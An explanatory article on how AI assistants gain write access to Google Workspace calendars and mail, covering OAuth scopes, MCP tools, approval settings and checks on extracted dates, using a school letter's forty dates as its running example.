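# Letting AI assistants write to Google Workspace and other accounts: permissions, integration, approval and audit

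## What happens when an assistant writes to your account

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. For their first few years they worked mostly on what the user typed or pasted into a chat, but they can now also work inside the user's other accounts. A user who links a Google account to Claude can have it search the mailbox, send a reply, move a file to the trash or add an appointment to the calendar, according to Anthropic's current help page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Google Workspace is a suite that includes Gmail, Google Calendar, Drive, Docs and several other applications. Organisations pay for it, and most households use the same applications through free accounts.

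A connector is the software that links an assistant to an outside account. Anthropic uses this term, while OpenAI prefers "app". OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* uses "plugin" to mean a package that may contain one or more apps. The integrator is the company or developer that runs the connector and holds its credentials. For example, Anthropic is the integrator for Claude's own Gmail connector.

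A write is any action that changes the account or reaches other people, such as creating, editing, deleting, sharing or sending. Reading can expose private information, but it doesn't change the account. A write takes effect even if the assistant misunderstood the request, and other people may see it before the user does.

### One letter, forty dates

For example, a school sends home a letter listing 40 dates for closures, parents' evenings, trips and payment deadlines over the year. Two parents share a Google family calendar that both can edit, separate from their individual calendars. One parent has connected a Google account to an assistant, uploads the letter as a file and asks the assistant to add everything to the family calendar.

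Families were among the expected users early on. *Claude takes research to new places*, Anthropic's post presenting Claude's Workspace integration, suggested that parents could have Claude scan their emails and calendar events for important commitments. That task only involves reading, while the parent with the letter wants 40 changes made to a calendar that somebody else also relies on.

### The path of the request

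The first step usually happened weeks earlier, when the parent connected the account. Nearly all such connections use OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The assistant sends the parent to Google's sign-in page, which lists the permissions the application is requesting. Each permission is called a scope, and one scope covers viewing and changing calendar events. If the parent agrees, Google issues the integrator an access token, a short-lived credential that must accompany every request.

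That token expires after an hour, according to Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*. To keep working after that, an integrator also asks for a refresh token, a long-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. An hour is plenty of time to add forty calendar entries, but the refresh token spares the parent another sign-in when the next letter arrives. It also keeps the connection usable on days when nobody is thinking about it. For Apple's iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar, OpenAI instead has users enter an app-specific password, which Apple generates for use in a single application.

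Once the parent uploads the letter, the model extracts structured fields such as title, date, time and place, which are called the parsed data. A line like "Sports day, Friday 11 June, 9.30 to 12, school field" becomes four or five values, and the model has to supply the year because the letter leaves it out. If the model misreads a date at this stage, the error is still only in the chat.

The model issues a tool call, a structured request to run a named function, because it has no direct route to Google. To issue one, it needs a list of the available functions, which the AI application can get through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Google's *MCP Reference* describes an MCP server as a proxy between an AI application and an external service, and a tool as a function that the server makes available. The application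 requests the server's list of tools and passes their descriptions to the model. Google's Calendar server offers nine tools, including `list_calendars`, `create_event`, `update_event` and `delete_event`.

For sports day, the model would choose `create_event` and fill in its arguments roughly like this:

```
{
  "summary":    "Sports day",
  "startTime":  "2027-06-11T09:30:00",
  "endTime":    "2027-06-11T12:00:00",
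  "location":   "School field",
  "calendarId": "<ID of the family calendar>"
}
```

Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists only the title, start and end as required. The other fields have defaults, and `calendarId` defaults to the user's primary calendar. If the model omits that field, sports day goes into the uploading parent's own calendar. The call still succeeds, but the other parent may never see the event. An assistant can avoid this by calling `list_calendars` first to find the right ID. Each call to `create_event` makes one event, or one repeating series if the model adds a recurrence rule, so a letter with 40 unrelated dates needs 40 calls, each of which can fail or go wrong independently.

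A tool call contains a function name and arguments but no credential, so the integrator's backend (the servers that run the connector) looks up the parent's access token, gets a new one if it has expired, and attaches it to the request. In Google's sample request, the token is in a header, separate from the body that holds the tool's name and arguments. The language model therefore doesn't need to handle the token. The backend is also one of the places where the process can pause for an approval prompt, which the user must accept before the action runs.

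The request then arrives at Google, where the MCP server uses the Google Calendar API, the interface through which other programs create and change events. Google checks that the token is valid, that its scopes cover the action, and that the parent may edit the calendar, since the server works within the same permissions as the user. Google may also ask the user to confirm changes to shared calendar events, which it classes as sensitive actions. These checks concern whether the change is authorised, not whether its details are correct. If the letter gave 18 June and the model wrote 11 June, the token is still valid and the entry goes in.

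When the write succeeds, the server returns a record of the new event, with a unique ID, a link, the time of creation and the creator's name and email address. The record has no field for the assistant. The model then summarizes the returned records in the chat, for example by saying that all 40 entries are now in the calendar. This summary is weaker evidence than the records because the model wrote it and could miscount. OpenAI similarly warns that a chat message does not establish that the provider completed a financial transaction made through ChatGPT.

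The other parent has not connected an account or agreed to any permissions. The assistant could change the family calendar because the uploading parent could change it.

### Reading, drafting and writing

How much a mistake costs depends a good deal on what kind of action the assistant took. The letter could give rise to any of these:

| Kind of action | Example with the school letter | Who else can notice |
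|---|---|---|
| Reading | Checking whether the family calendar already has a sports day in June | Nobody |
| Drafting | Leaving an unsent email to the teacher in the Drafts folder | Nobody, until a person sends it |
| Writing to one's own data | Adding the dates to the uploading parent's own calendar, which nobody else can see | Nobody |
| Writing that reaches others | Adding the dates to the family calendar, inviting a grandparent, or emailing the teacher | The other parent, the grandparent or the teacher |

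Saving a draft changes the account, so it is technically a write, but a person still has to send the email. In Google's example, a user asks for a draft email approving a marketing plan, the assistant creates it, and the user reviews it and sends it from Gmail. Google's calendar tools have no equivalent of the Drafts folder. `create_event` adds the entry directly to the calendar, so a parent who wants to check the 40 dates first has to do so in the chat, before the assistant calls the tool.

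You can't reliably tell from a tool's name whom it will affect. A `create_event` call can create a private note or send a message to someone else, depending on the calendar and the list of attendees. Google emails all attendees by default. If the parent says "and include Grandma" and the model lists her as an attendee on every entry, she could receive 40 invitations.

The actions an assistant can take also depend on whether Google treats its integrator as a partner. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) compares the tools on Google's public servers with what the older APIs allow. The public Gmail server can search mail, read threads and create drafts, but Google reserves sending, replying and forwarding for partners and has not said who qualifies. Claude's connector offers all three. An independent developer's assistant can therefore be limited to drafts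 even if the user has granted it the same scopes as Claude's. The gaps in the Calendar server matter less to this family. It can create, change and delete events but cannot create or share a calendar, so the parents have to set up the family calendar themselves.

### From reading to acting

At the end of 2025, Claude could read a Google account, but the December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* ruled out creating or modifying emails and calendar events. Claude's phone apps were a partial exception, since they had been able to draft calendar events through the phone's own apps from 3 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*.

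OpenAI announced on 18 March 2026 that ChatGPT's Google and Microsoft apps could make changes as well as read and summarise, according to *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps*. Users could now have ChatGPT create documents and spreadsheets and schedule meetings in Google Calendar or Outlook. Accounts of the email feature differ. That article describes ChatGPT sending mail through Outlook, while The AI Report (2026) describes a draft that appears in Outlook for the user to review and send. In June, ChatGPT gained actions in the workplace messaging service Slack, such as joining a channel, setting a reminder or uploading a file, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu*.

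Anthropic followed in the summer, adding write tools to Claude's connector for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's rival to Workspace, according to an entry later than 1 July in its *Release notes*. Claude could now send email, manage calendar events and update files, but its access to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, stayed read-only. An organisation's administrators had to consent before members could use the new tools. Claude became able to send email through Gmail in August, and Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported the change on the 19th. Schoon noted in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that users still have to ask for a reply but can choose to let Claude send it without seeing it first.

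Schoon described approval before each email as the default. Anthropic's current page describes the same default, except in a setting called Auto mode, where Claude can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. According to the page, the check can miss risky actions. Schoon also reported that only paying customers could have Claude send mail, but the current page says the Google connectors are available to all users and mentions no such limit.

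While the assistants gained these abilities, Google was building the tools they would connect to. On 1 May, it opened a public developer preview of MCP tools for Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Chat and contacts (*New*, 2026). On 24 November, it announced the general availability of MCP servers for eight products: Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks (*Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). Thota and Calder (2026) presented the same release to Google's cloud customers that day in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*.

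Smith reports that the accompanying new terms require any tool driven by an AI agent to reach Workspace through Google's MCP servers from 1 February 2027. Until now, integrators could write their own code to call the Calendar API directly, and conventional software may continue to do so. An agent that does so after the deadline will breach the terms and be subject to lower usage limits. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* describes a backlash from business customers and developers, who said the new controls could make agents harder to build. For the family with the letter, the rule mostly determines whose software connects the assistant to the calendar.

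ChatGPT now also connects to Apple accounts, through plugins for iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar that OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date to 27 October 2026. According to OpenAI, eligible users can also set up a ChatGPT task that starts when a new Gmail message arrives, rather than when someone types a request. If an action in the task needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. If the user's settings allow the action, ChatGPT makes an automatic write, which nobody has approved beforehand. The school's next letter could arrive by email at 11:00 and be in the family calendar by 11:05, while both parents are at work.

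## Choosing the permissions and getting them granted

When the parent clicked "Allow" to connect the Google account, they agreed to which data the assistant could reach, what kinds of changes it could make and whether it could keep working while nobody was there. The integrator had already made most of these choices, because it picks the scopes before any user sees them, and the parent could only accept or refuse them. An employee with a work account may also need an administrator's approval.

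### The OAuth flow, step by step

An integrator first registers its application with Google and receives an OAuth client, which identifies the application in every later exchange. Google's *Manage OAuth Clients* compares the client ID to a username and the client secret to a password. The integrator also registers a redirect address, where Google sends people after they sign in. If a later request names an unregistered address, Google returns an error.

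When the parent clicks "Connect", the assistant sends the browser to Google with a request that contains roughly these values:

```
response_type          code
client_id              <the integrator's client ID>
redirect_uri           <the registered redirect address>
scope                  calendar.events
access_type            offline
state                  <random value>
code_challenge         <hash of a secret the connector keeps>
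code_challenge_method  S256
```

Google's full scope names begin with a web address, so `calendar.events` is an abbreviation.

After signing in, the parent can accept some of the requested permissions on the consent screen and refuse others. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* gives the example of a user who grants a productivity app access to Calendar but not Gmail, though the app asked for both. A connector therefore has to check which scopes it actually received. Otherwise, an assistant might tell the parent it will add 40 entries and then fail on the first one.

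If the parent agrees, Google sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code, a short-lived value that works once. The integrator's backend sends this code directly to Google, together with its client ID and secret, and receives the access token in return. The token therefore doesn't pass through the browser, where other software might see it.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), an addition to OAuth, protects the code on its way to the connector. The connector first generates a long random string, the verifier, and sends Google only a hash of it, which can't practically be reversed. When the connector later exchanges the code for a token, it sends the verifier, and Google checks that its hash matches the one from the first request. Someone who copied the code out of the browser can't exchange it without the verifier. PKCE matters most for phone and desktop apps,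 which can't keep a client secret because the whole app sits on the user's device. MCP requires PKCE of all clients that use its authorization rules. Separately, the connector checks that the `state` value comes back unchanged, which shows that the reply belongs to a request it started.

A web application gets a refresh token only if it requests one. Setting `access_type=offline` satisfies both Google's Calendar guide and its general guide to its MCP servers. The Calendar guide also lists a scope named `offline_access` as an alternative, but according to the general guide, that scope alone doesn't produce a refresh token. Google reliably issues the token only the first time a user grants offline access, so a connector that loses it should send the user through the consent screen again.

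A refresh token doesn't expire after an hour or a day, but several things can end it. The parent can remove the application from the list of connections in the Google Account settings. If an application is open to outside users and its developer has left it in "testing" status, consent and tokens expire after seven days, according to the automation company StackAI, so a home-made assistant can work for a week and then stop. Google also deletes any OAuth client that has been idle for six months, with 30 days' notice by email, and every token issued through that client stops working. In all these cases, what the assistant has already written remains, so if the parent disconnects it in October, the 40 entries stay in the calendar.

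### Three classes of scope

Google sorts scopes by how much user data they expose, and an application that asks for more exposure faces a longer review.

| Class | Examples | What Google reviews | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | `drive.file`, `gmail.labels` | The application's name, logo and web domain | 2–3 business days |
| Sensitive | `gmail.send`, reading Calendar events | Whether the application needs each scope and uses it as described | 10 business days |
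| Restricted | `gmail.compose`, `gmail.readonly`, `drive` | The same, plus the type of application and, in most cases, its security | 6 weeks |

The estimates come from Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Google says they depend on how quickly the developer responds. Calendar scopes aren't on Google's list of restricted scopes, so an assistant that only manages calendars avoids the longest review.

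For a sensitive scope, the integrator has to explain in writing why it needs the scope and why a narrower one wouldn't do. Google's *Sensitive scope verification* also asks for a video that shows the consent process and each feature that depends on the scope. A vague explanation can delay verification. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* lists it as a common problem and asks for a separate rationale for each API.

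Google allows only certain types of application to use restricted scopes, and the permitted types vary by product. If the application can access restricted data from or through a third-party server, an independent assessor approved by Google must also test its security, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. This condition almost always applies to an assistant whose model runs in the cloud. The assessment follows the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) framework, and how demanding it is depends on the sensitivity of the data, the number of users and Google's internal risk indicators. Google doesn't charge for the assessment, but the assessor charges the developer a price they agree between them.

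The integrator has to repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, starting from the approval date on the assessor's last letter. Each round is a complete test, even if the application hasn't changed. If the integrator leaves a critical vulnerability open for too long, Google may suspend its use of the API.

An unverified application that requests sensitive or restricted scopes can still run, but users see a warning screen and only 100 of them can connect over the project's lifetime, a limit Google doesn't reset. A verified application triggers the same warning if it requests a scope that Google hasn't approved. This can happen by accident when an integrator builds on someone else's platform. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a post on the automation platform n8n's forum, a developer going through verification needed only to send mail and manage calendars,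 but Google detected requests for four wider Gmail scopes, including full access. The developer believed these came from n8n's own handling of credentials.

Google exempts applications from verification if they are in testing, internal to one organisation, or used only by the developer and a few personal acquaintances. A parent who builds an assistant for the household therefore doesn't need a six-week review. For its MCP servers, Google also offers a "personal mode", which creates a client that works for a single Google Account and needs no verification. The other parent couldn't sign in through that client, but would still see anything it wrote to the shared calendar.

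### The narrowest scope for common tasks

Google requires integrators to ask for the least access that makes a feature work. Even the narrowest scope usually permits more than the task needs, as this table shows:

| Task | Narrowest workable scope | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Check when someone is free | `calendar.events.freebusy` | Checking availability on every calendar the user can access |
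| Add events to an existing shared calendar | `calendar.events` | Reading, changing and deleting events on all the user's calendars |
| Add events to a calendar the user owns | `calendar.events.owned` (ordinary API only) | Reading, changing and deleting events on every calendar the user owns |
| Add events to a new, separate calendar | `calendar.app.created` (ordinary API only) | Creating more calendars, and changing and deleting events on them |
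| Send an email | `gmail.send` | Sending anything to anyone, but not reading mail |
| Draft an email | `gmail.compose` | Sending it, or any other email |
| Search and summarise mail | `gmail.readonly` | Reading every message, and the Gmail settings |
| Label, archive or trash mail | `gmail.modify` | Reading all mail, and writing and sending new messages |
| Edit files the user chooses | `drive.file` | Deleting those files, and creating new ones |
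| Reorganise an entire Drive | `drive` | Reading, editing and deleting every file |

Gmail has no drafts-only permission for users who want to check each email before it goes out. Google describes `gmail.compose` as "Manage drafts and send emails", and its reference for the function that sends an existing draft accepts that scope. The public Gmail server described earlier is limited to drafts by the tools Google offers there, but its token could send mail through the ordinary API.

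Google classes `gmail.send` as sensitive but `gmail.compose` as restricted, so an integrator faces a heavier review for offering drafts than for sending mail outright. This can make drafting, the safer feature, more expensive for a small integrator to offer. A likely reason for the stricter class is that an app that manages drafts must be able to read them, whereas `gmail.send` doesn't let an app read anything in the mailbox. In the support thread *Can You Create a Draft with a Gmail Action*, a representative of the integration platform Pipedream explained that its main Gmail app could send email but not create a draft, because it didn't yet have the restricted scope.

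Drive has a much better option, the `drive.file` scope, which lets an application see, edit, create and delete only the files that the user opens or creates with it. Google classes this scope as non-sensitive. The full `drive` scope covers everything in the user's Drive and is restricted. To share an existing file under the narrower scope, the user selects it in Google's Picker, a file-selection window that an application can open. A parent who wants help with a lunch money spreadsheet would pick that file, and the application would have no access to the family's tax documents.

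Integrators can undo this advantage by adding a second scope. Google's general MCP guide pairs `drive.file` with `drive.readonly`, a restricted scope that lets the application read every file. The assistant can then change only the chosen spreadsheet, but it can also read the tax documents. It needs that wider access to search a whole Drive, but not to edit a file the user has already picked.

According to the same general guide, agents can schedule meetings, but the guide lists only three Calendar scopes for developers to add, all of them read-only. The Calendar server's own guide adds a fourth, `calendar.events`. Google's reference for `create_event` confirms that the tool requires either `calendar.events` or the broader `calendar`. An integrator who copied only the general guide's list would build a connector that can read the family calendar but can't add events to it.

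`calendar.events` is the better of the two scopes that work. The broader one also allows sharing and permanently deleting calendars, according to Google's *CalendarScopes*, and neither is needed for 40 school dates.

### Keeping the school dates in a separate calendar

`calendar.events` still reaches every calendar the parent can edit, which could include a work or sports club calendar. The `calendar.app.created` scope seems to avoid this problem. It lets an application create secondary calendars, which are additional to the user's main one, and see, create, change and delete events on those. An assistant with only this scope could create a calendar named "School" and put all 40 dates there. If it misread the letter, the errors would affect only that calendar.

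This works through the ordinary Calendar API. Google's *Events* reference lists `calendar.app.created` and `calendar.events.owned` among the scopes accepted for adding an event. The MCP tool `create_event` accepts neither. External AI agents can use the API only until the February deadline, which is weeks away. After that, Google will require them to use its MCP servers or its command-line tool, `gwscli`. Google exempts agents that an organisation runs internally, so they can keep using the API and its narrower scopes.

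The scope doesn't cover the family calendar that the parents already share, because the assistant didn't create it. It also doesn't let the assistant change who can see a calendar, so the uploading parent would have to share "School" with the other parent by hand.

With an MCP-based assistant, the parents can create the "School" calendar themselves and tell the assistant to use it. That keeps the entries together and makes them easier to check, but the token would still work on every other calendar, so the limit depends on the assistant filling in the right `calendarId`.

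### Why a scope can't say "add these 40 events and delete nothing"

Google defines scopes in advance, and they are the same for everyone. A scope can't include a number, a date range or the ID of one calendar, but the parent's request is for 40 events in one school year on the family calendar.

Google's list of Calendar scopes has no create-only permission, and each scope that lets an application create ordinary events also lets it change them. Deleting events doesn't require a separate permission either. *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards*, from the identity-management company Okta, shows that the "Delete Event" action in Okta's connector needs only `calendar.events`. Gmail has a narrower scope, `gmail.send`, which lets an application send new mail without giving it access to existing mail. A similar scope for Calendar would remove the risk of deletion, but it still wouldn't limit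 how many events an application could create.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request permissions in more detail than scopes allow, using structured fields such as the amount and recipient of a payment. Google's Calendar documentation lists only fixed scopes.

The integrator can add many of the missing limits in its own software. It can leave `delete_event` out of the list of tools it gives the model, so the model can't request a deletion. Its backend can also inspect each tool call before attaching the token. For the school letter, it could reject any call whose `calendarId` isn't the family calendar's, stop after 40 successful creations, and refuse to run `update_event` on anything the assistant didn't create. With all these restrictions, the assistant would behave almost exactly as if the parent had granted the narrow permission that Google doesn't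 offer.

Google doesn't enforce these action controls, so the token stored by the integrator still permits deletions on every calendar the parent can edit. If a bug skips the check, or somebody steals the token and uses it outside the assistant, only the scope still limits what can be done. It therefore makes sense to choose the narrowest scope first and add action controls afterwards.

### When an administrator has to approve

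A parent's consent is enough in a household, but in an organisation that uses Google Workspace, administrators can block sensitive scopes for any OAuth client they haven't marked as trusted. An employee may then click "Allow" and still get an error. Google's verification doesn't override the block, because it only establishes that an application meets Google's conditions for public use.

ChatGPT has its own controls in addition to Google's. The administrator of a company's ChatGPT workspace decides which Google actions members can use, and ChatGPT requests the scopes those actions need. The company's Google administrator, who may be a different person in another department, decides whether to approve those scopes. OpenAI advises administrators to approve the scope for any action they want people to use and leave that action on, and to turn off every action that requires a scope they don't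 want to approve.

Suppose a company wants ChatGPT to read calendars but never change them. Its Google administrator approves the read-only scopes and withholds `calendar.events`. Its ChatGPT administrator has to turn off creating, changing and deleting events, because all three need that scope. If one of these actions stays on, a user who tries it might get an authorization error, or might be unable to connect at all. OpenAI warns that some of these failures happen before ChatGPT receives useful information about which scope Google blocked, which makes them hard to diagnose from the user's side.

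A company that wants ChatGPT to create meetings but not delete them can't set that limit through Google's approval. It has to approve `calendar.events` and turn off the delete action in ChatGPT. As in the school letter example, Google's permission allows more than is wanted, but here an administrator restricts it instead of the integrator.

The rule applies again whenever the assistant gains a new ability. According to OpenAI, existing connections keep working when new scopes are added, but users may have to reconnect before a new action works. Turning an action off later doesn't necessarily reduce the permissions Google has already granted, and OpenAI tells administrators to manage those permissions separately. A company that tries write access for a month and then disables it should therefore also check its permissions in Google.

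### Whose account the assistant uses

So far the assistant has acted as the parent, with the parent's own permissions. This is called user-delegated access, and it's how most people connect an assistant. It's easy for the user to set up and revoke. Its weakness is that a person's account gives access to much more than any one task needs. For example, the parent needs help with only one calendar, but the token covers all of the parent's calendars.

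A dedicated account avoids this. The parents create a new Google account for the assistant, share only the family calendar with it, and connect that account instead of their own. The scope is still `calendar.events`, but "all calendars" now means the family calendar and the new account's own empty one. The assistant has no old mail to read or work calendar to damage. In July 2026, Google added an access level to the Calendar API, `writerWithoutPrivateAccess`, that suits this arrangement. It lets an account read and edit a calendar's ordinary events but shows private ones only as busy time. If a parent marked a medical appointment as private, the assistant would see only that the time was taken.

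The dedicated account can still change or delete the other parent's ordinary entries on the family calendar, and it needs its own good password and recovery method. If the model omits `calendarId`, the event goes into the new account's primary calendar, where neither parent is likely to look. It's still the best way for a family to confine an MCP-based assistant to one existing calendar, because Google enforces the limit through ordinary calendar sharing, which doesn't depend on the model or the integrator getting anything right.

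Organisations have a third option, a service account with domain-wide delegation. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Domain-wide delegation lets it act as any user in the organisation, within a list of scopes that an administrator authorises, so no user sees a consent screen. A school's IT department could use one to add the same 40 dates to 60 teachers' calendars without asking each teacher to sign in.

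Domain-wide delegation concentrates the risk because one credential can reach every calendar in the organisation and, with Gmail scopes, every mailbox. Individual teachers didn't grant this access, so they can't revoke it. For an assistant that helps one person at a time, user-delegated access is safer and has few drawbacks. Domain-wide delegation makes more sense for a central task with a fixed set of actions, and even then the administrator should authorise as few scopes as possible.

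Google's MCP servers require confirmation of sensitive actions even with delegation, so a program running unattended can complete only actions that don't need confirmation. A service account can also act as itself, without delegation, but then it can't add guests to an event. A household has no Workspace administrator to grant domain-wide delegation, so in practice the parents choose between their own account and a dedicated one.

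### Marking a client as an AI agent

Since 11 November 2026, Google's MCP servers have rejected requests from user-delegated clients unless the integrator has selected "Use this client for an AI-powered agent" in the client's settings. Personal mode selects it automatically. The setting tells Google that the requests come from an agent, and Google's administrator controls include policies specifically for external agents. Selecting it doesn't change the scopes.

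Google's announcement gave integrators until 12 November to mark an existing client as an agent client. A client not marked by then stays a non-agent client, and the integrator has to create a new one to use the MCP servers. People who connected through the old client must then consent again, since their tokens belong to it. If a product has both an assistant and conventional features, such as a booking page that syncs with Google Calendar, Google asks for a separate client for each, so an administrator could block the assistant without breaking the booking page.

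Service accounts with domain-wide delegation are an exception because Google has no such setting for them. The administrator controls their access through the delegation settings instead. An integrator could have a correctly marked client for its users and an unmarked service account doing similar work in the background, so an administrator reviewing AI access should look for both.

### Permissions for each flow in Workspace Studio

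Google Workspace Studio, Google's own tool for building automated flows, divides permissions more finely than most assistants do. A flow is a fixed series of steps, such as "when an email arrives, extract the dates, then create events". The first time a user adds a step that needs a Google service, Google asks the user to approve the scopes for that step. The flow then runs in the background with only the approved scopes, so each flow is in effect a separate, restricted client. Administrators can see all active flows, pause one, or revoke a single scope.

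A general-purpose assistant can't easily copy this, because nobody knows in advance what the user will ask for, so it needs enough permission for a range of possible requests. A flow does the same thing each time, so its permissions can match its steps. For a school that emails a new letter every term, a flow might be more suitable.

The steps themselves aren't always as narrow as Google's talk of minimum permissions suggests. A flow for the emailed school letter would need three:

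| Step | Main scopes |
|---|---|
| When I get an email | `gmail.readonly`, plus two scopes for triggering the flow |
| Extract | `drive`, `documents`, `spreadsheets` and a search scope |
| Create event | `calendar.events` |

The extraction step has permission to edit and delete every file in the parent's Drive, although the letter is in an email and the result goes to a calendar. Google uses the same four scopes for all of Studio's general AI steps, presumably because some of them work with files. An administrator could withdraw the `drive` scope, but the extraction step might then stop working. The "Draft an email" step is similarly broad, with `gmail.send` as well as `gmail.compose`, although "Draft a reply" works without `gmail.send`. This makes little practical difference because `gmail.compose` also allows sending.

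### Asking for more permission later

An integrator can request permissions as they are needed. If a parent initially wants to know only what's on next week, the assistant needs only `calendar.events.readonly`. It can ask for `calendar.events` when the first school letter arrives and the parent wants to add something to the calendar.

The MCP specification, in its revision of 28 July 2026, includes a standard way for an AI application to get additional scopes, called step-up authorization. If a tool call arrives with a token that lacks a necessary scope, the server responds with the HTTP status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and lists the scopes the call needs. The application sends the user back to the consent screen with a larger request, receives a new token and retries the call. It should request its existing scopes along with the missing one, because otherwise the new token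 could, for example, allow it to write events but not list calendars.

A call to a tool may fail even though the tool appears in the assistant's list. Google's Calendar guide mentions tool calls that fail with a 401 or 403 error after the tool list has loaded successfully. If `create_event` is in the list, the server offers that tool, but the scopes in the token determine whether this user's assistant can call it.

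Step-up requests are easier to judge than a long list of permissions shown when the account is first connected. The parent has just asked for 40 calendar entries, so a request to change calendar events makes sense. A request to send email at that moment would look odd, and the parent could refuse it. However, requesting a scope later doesn't narrow it, and the assistant keeps `calendar.events` until someone revokes it, even after the 40 entries are in.

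Requesting scopes late has limits for integrators too. Google must still verify every sensitive or restricted scope before they request it from the public, and an organisation's administrator may have blocked the new scope. Somebody also has to be present to answer the request. If the parent has granted only read access and the next letter triggers a task at 11:00, the assistant can read the dates but can't add any until the parent approves. If a family wants entries to appear while both parents are at work, the integrator has to get write access beforehand, ideally while a parent is setting up the task and can see what the permission is for.

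## Turning parsed text into a correct write

Google doesn't check events against the letter, so their accuracy depends on the model that reads the letter and on the integrator's backend, which can check the model's output before sending anything. Ordinary code is better suited to most of these checks than a second pass through the model. For example, code works out the weekday of a date the same way every time, and a developer can test it.

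A careful backend handles the letter in seven steps:

| Step | What happens to the letter | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | The model copies each entry into fixed fields | Missing or malformed fields | A wrong value in the right format, or a skipped entry |
| Normalise | Code turns "11 June, 9.30" into a full date and time | Text with no valid reading | A wrong choice between two valid readings |
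| Validate | Code checks weekdays, date ranges and the order of times | Values that contradict each other | A date that is exactly a week off |
| Compare | Code lists what the family calendar already holds | Entries that are already there | The same event under another name |
| Write | The backend sends one call per entry | Requests that Google rejects | Any well-formed mistake |
| Read back | The backend fetches each new event and compares it with the plan | A wrong calendar, a shifted time or a lost entry | Mistakes already in the plan |
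| Report | The backend lists what it added, skipped and couldn't settle | Whatever the parent notices | Whatever the parent doesn't |

### Extracting the entries

The integrator defines a schema, a fixed list of fields with a type for each, and has the model fill it in once per entry. Suppose line 17 of the letter reads "Thursday 03/04/2027, Year 4 museum trip, back by 4". The model might return this:

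```
{
  "line":          17,
  "source_text":   "Thursday 03/04/2027, Year 4 museum trip, back by 4",
  "title":         "Year 4 museum trip",
  "weekday_text":  "Thursday",
  "date_text":     "03/04/2027",
  "start_text":    null,
  "end_text":      "4",
  "place_text":    null
}
```

Here the model copies the letter's wording for dates and times, and code converts it. If the model returned only `2027-04-03`, the backend could not detect that the letter gave the day as Thursday or that the date could be read two ways.

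The schema should let the model leave a field empty. The letter gives no departure time for the museum trip, and a model that has to fill in `start_text` may supply a plausible 9:00, which later checks can't distinguish from a real time. But Google's `create_event` tool requires a start and an end, so the integrator needs a rule for missing times. The rule could be to create an all-day entry with "back by 4" in the description, or to ask the parent.

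The `source_text` field keeps the original passage beside the values the model took from it. Code can search the letter for that exact passage, and if it isn't there, the model has altered or invented something. A parent reviewing the entries can also compare "Thursday 03/04/2027" with "Thursday 4 March" without hunting through the letter. The search is weaker for a photographed letter, because the searchable text comes from software that read the image. If that software misread an 8 as a 3, the passage and the searchable text contain the same mistake, so the parent should see the relevant part of the image instead.

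Checking the output against a schema doesn't catch entries the model skipped. Code can look for them by counting everything in the letter that looks like a date. If it finds 43 dates and the model returned 40 entries, the extra three may not be missed entries, since one could be the date of the letter, but the backend should account for each one.

### What an accuracy score means for 40 entries

The same model can get very different scores depending on whether developers measure extraction per field, per entry or per document. Suppose a model gets 99% of fields right, and each of the 40 entries has five fields (title, date, start, end and place). The letter then has 200 fields, and the model gets two of them wrong on average. If the errors are independent, an entry has a 0.99⁵ chance of being fully correct, or about 95%, and the whole letter has a 0.99²⁰⁰ chance, or about 13%. If the model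 gets 99.9% of fields right, the chance that the whole letter is correct rises to 82%. Raising that chance to 95% would require getting about 99.97% of fields right.

Errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads the letter's date format could get every numeric date wrong, while a cleanly typed letter may produce no errors. Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rules. A score that covers only the fields a model returned ignores skipped entries, and a score that requires identical text counts "9.30" as wrong when the answer key has "09:30". For a calendar, the most useful figure is the share of the letter's entries that end up with the right date and time, with skipped entries counted as wrong, because a small mistake in a title rarely makes anyone miss an event.

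### Settling ambiguous dates

When an ambiguous date includes a weekday, code can try both readings and keep the one that matches. For example, "Thursday 03/04/2027" could mean 3 April or 4 March. A model might reasonably choose 3 April because the letter writes sports day as "Friday 11 June", with the day first. But 3 April 2027 is a Saturday and 4 March is a Thursday, so the code would choose 4 March.

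This works for most dates. A reader could confuse 66 pairs of dates by swapping day and month, and in 60 of those pairs the two dates fall on different weekdays in a non-leap year. The exceptions include 7 January and 1 July, which are both Thursdays in 2027. Both fall within the school year, so a range check can't distinguish them. The backend could look at the letter's other numeric dates instead. A date such as 06/18/2027 can only have the month first, which suggests that 01/07/2027 means 7 January. If the letter mixes formats, the parent has to decide.

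Sometimes neither reading of a date matches the weekday given. In 2027, 5 April is a Monday and 4 May is a Tuesday, so "Thursday 05/04/2027" means the school made a mistake or the model misread the line. The backend should show the parent that line and leave the entry out until they answer.

Weekdays also help when the letter leaves out the year, since 11 June is a Friday in 2027 but a Thursday in 2026 and a Sunday in 2028. A weekday check misses errors of exactly one week, such as misreading 18 June as 11 June, because both dates fall on the same weekday. Code that independently reads the date from `source_text` could catch such an error, provided the model copied the passage correctly.

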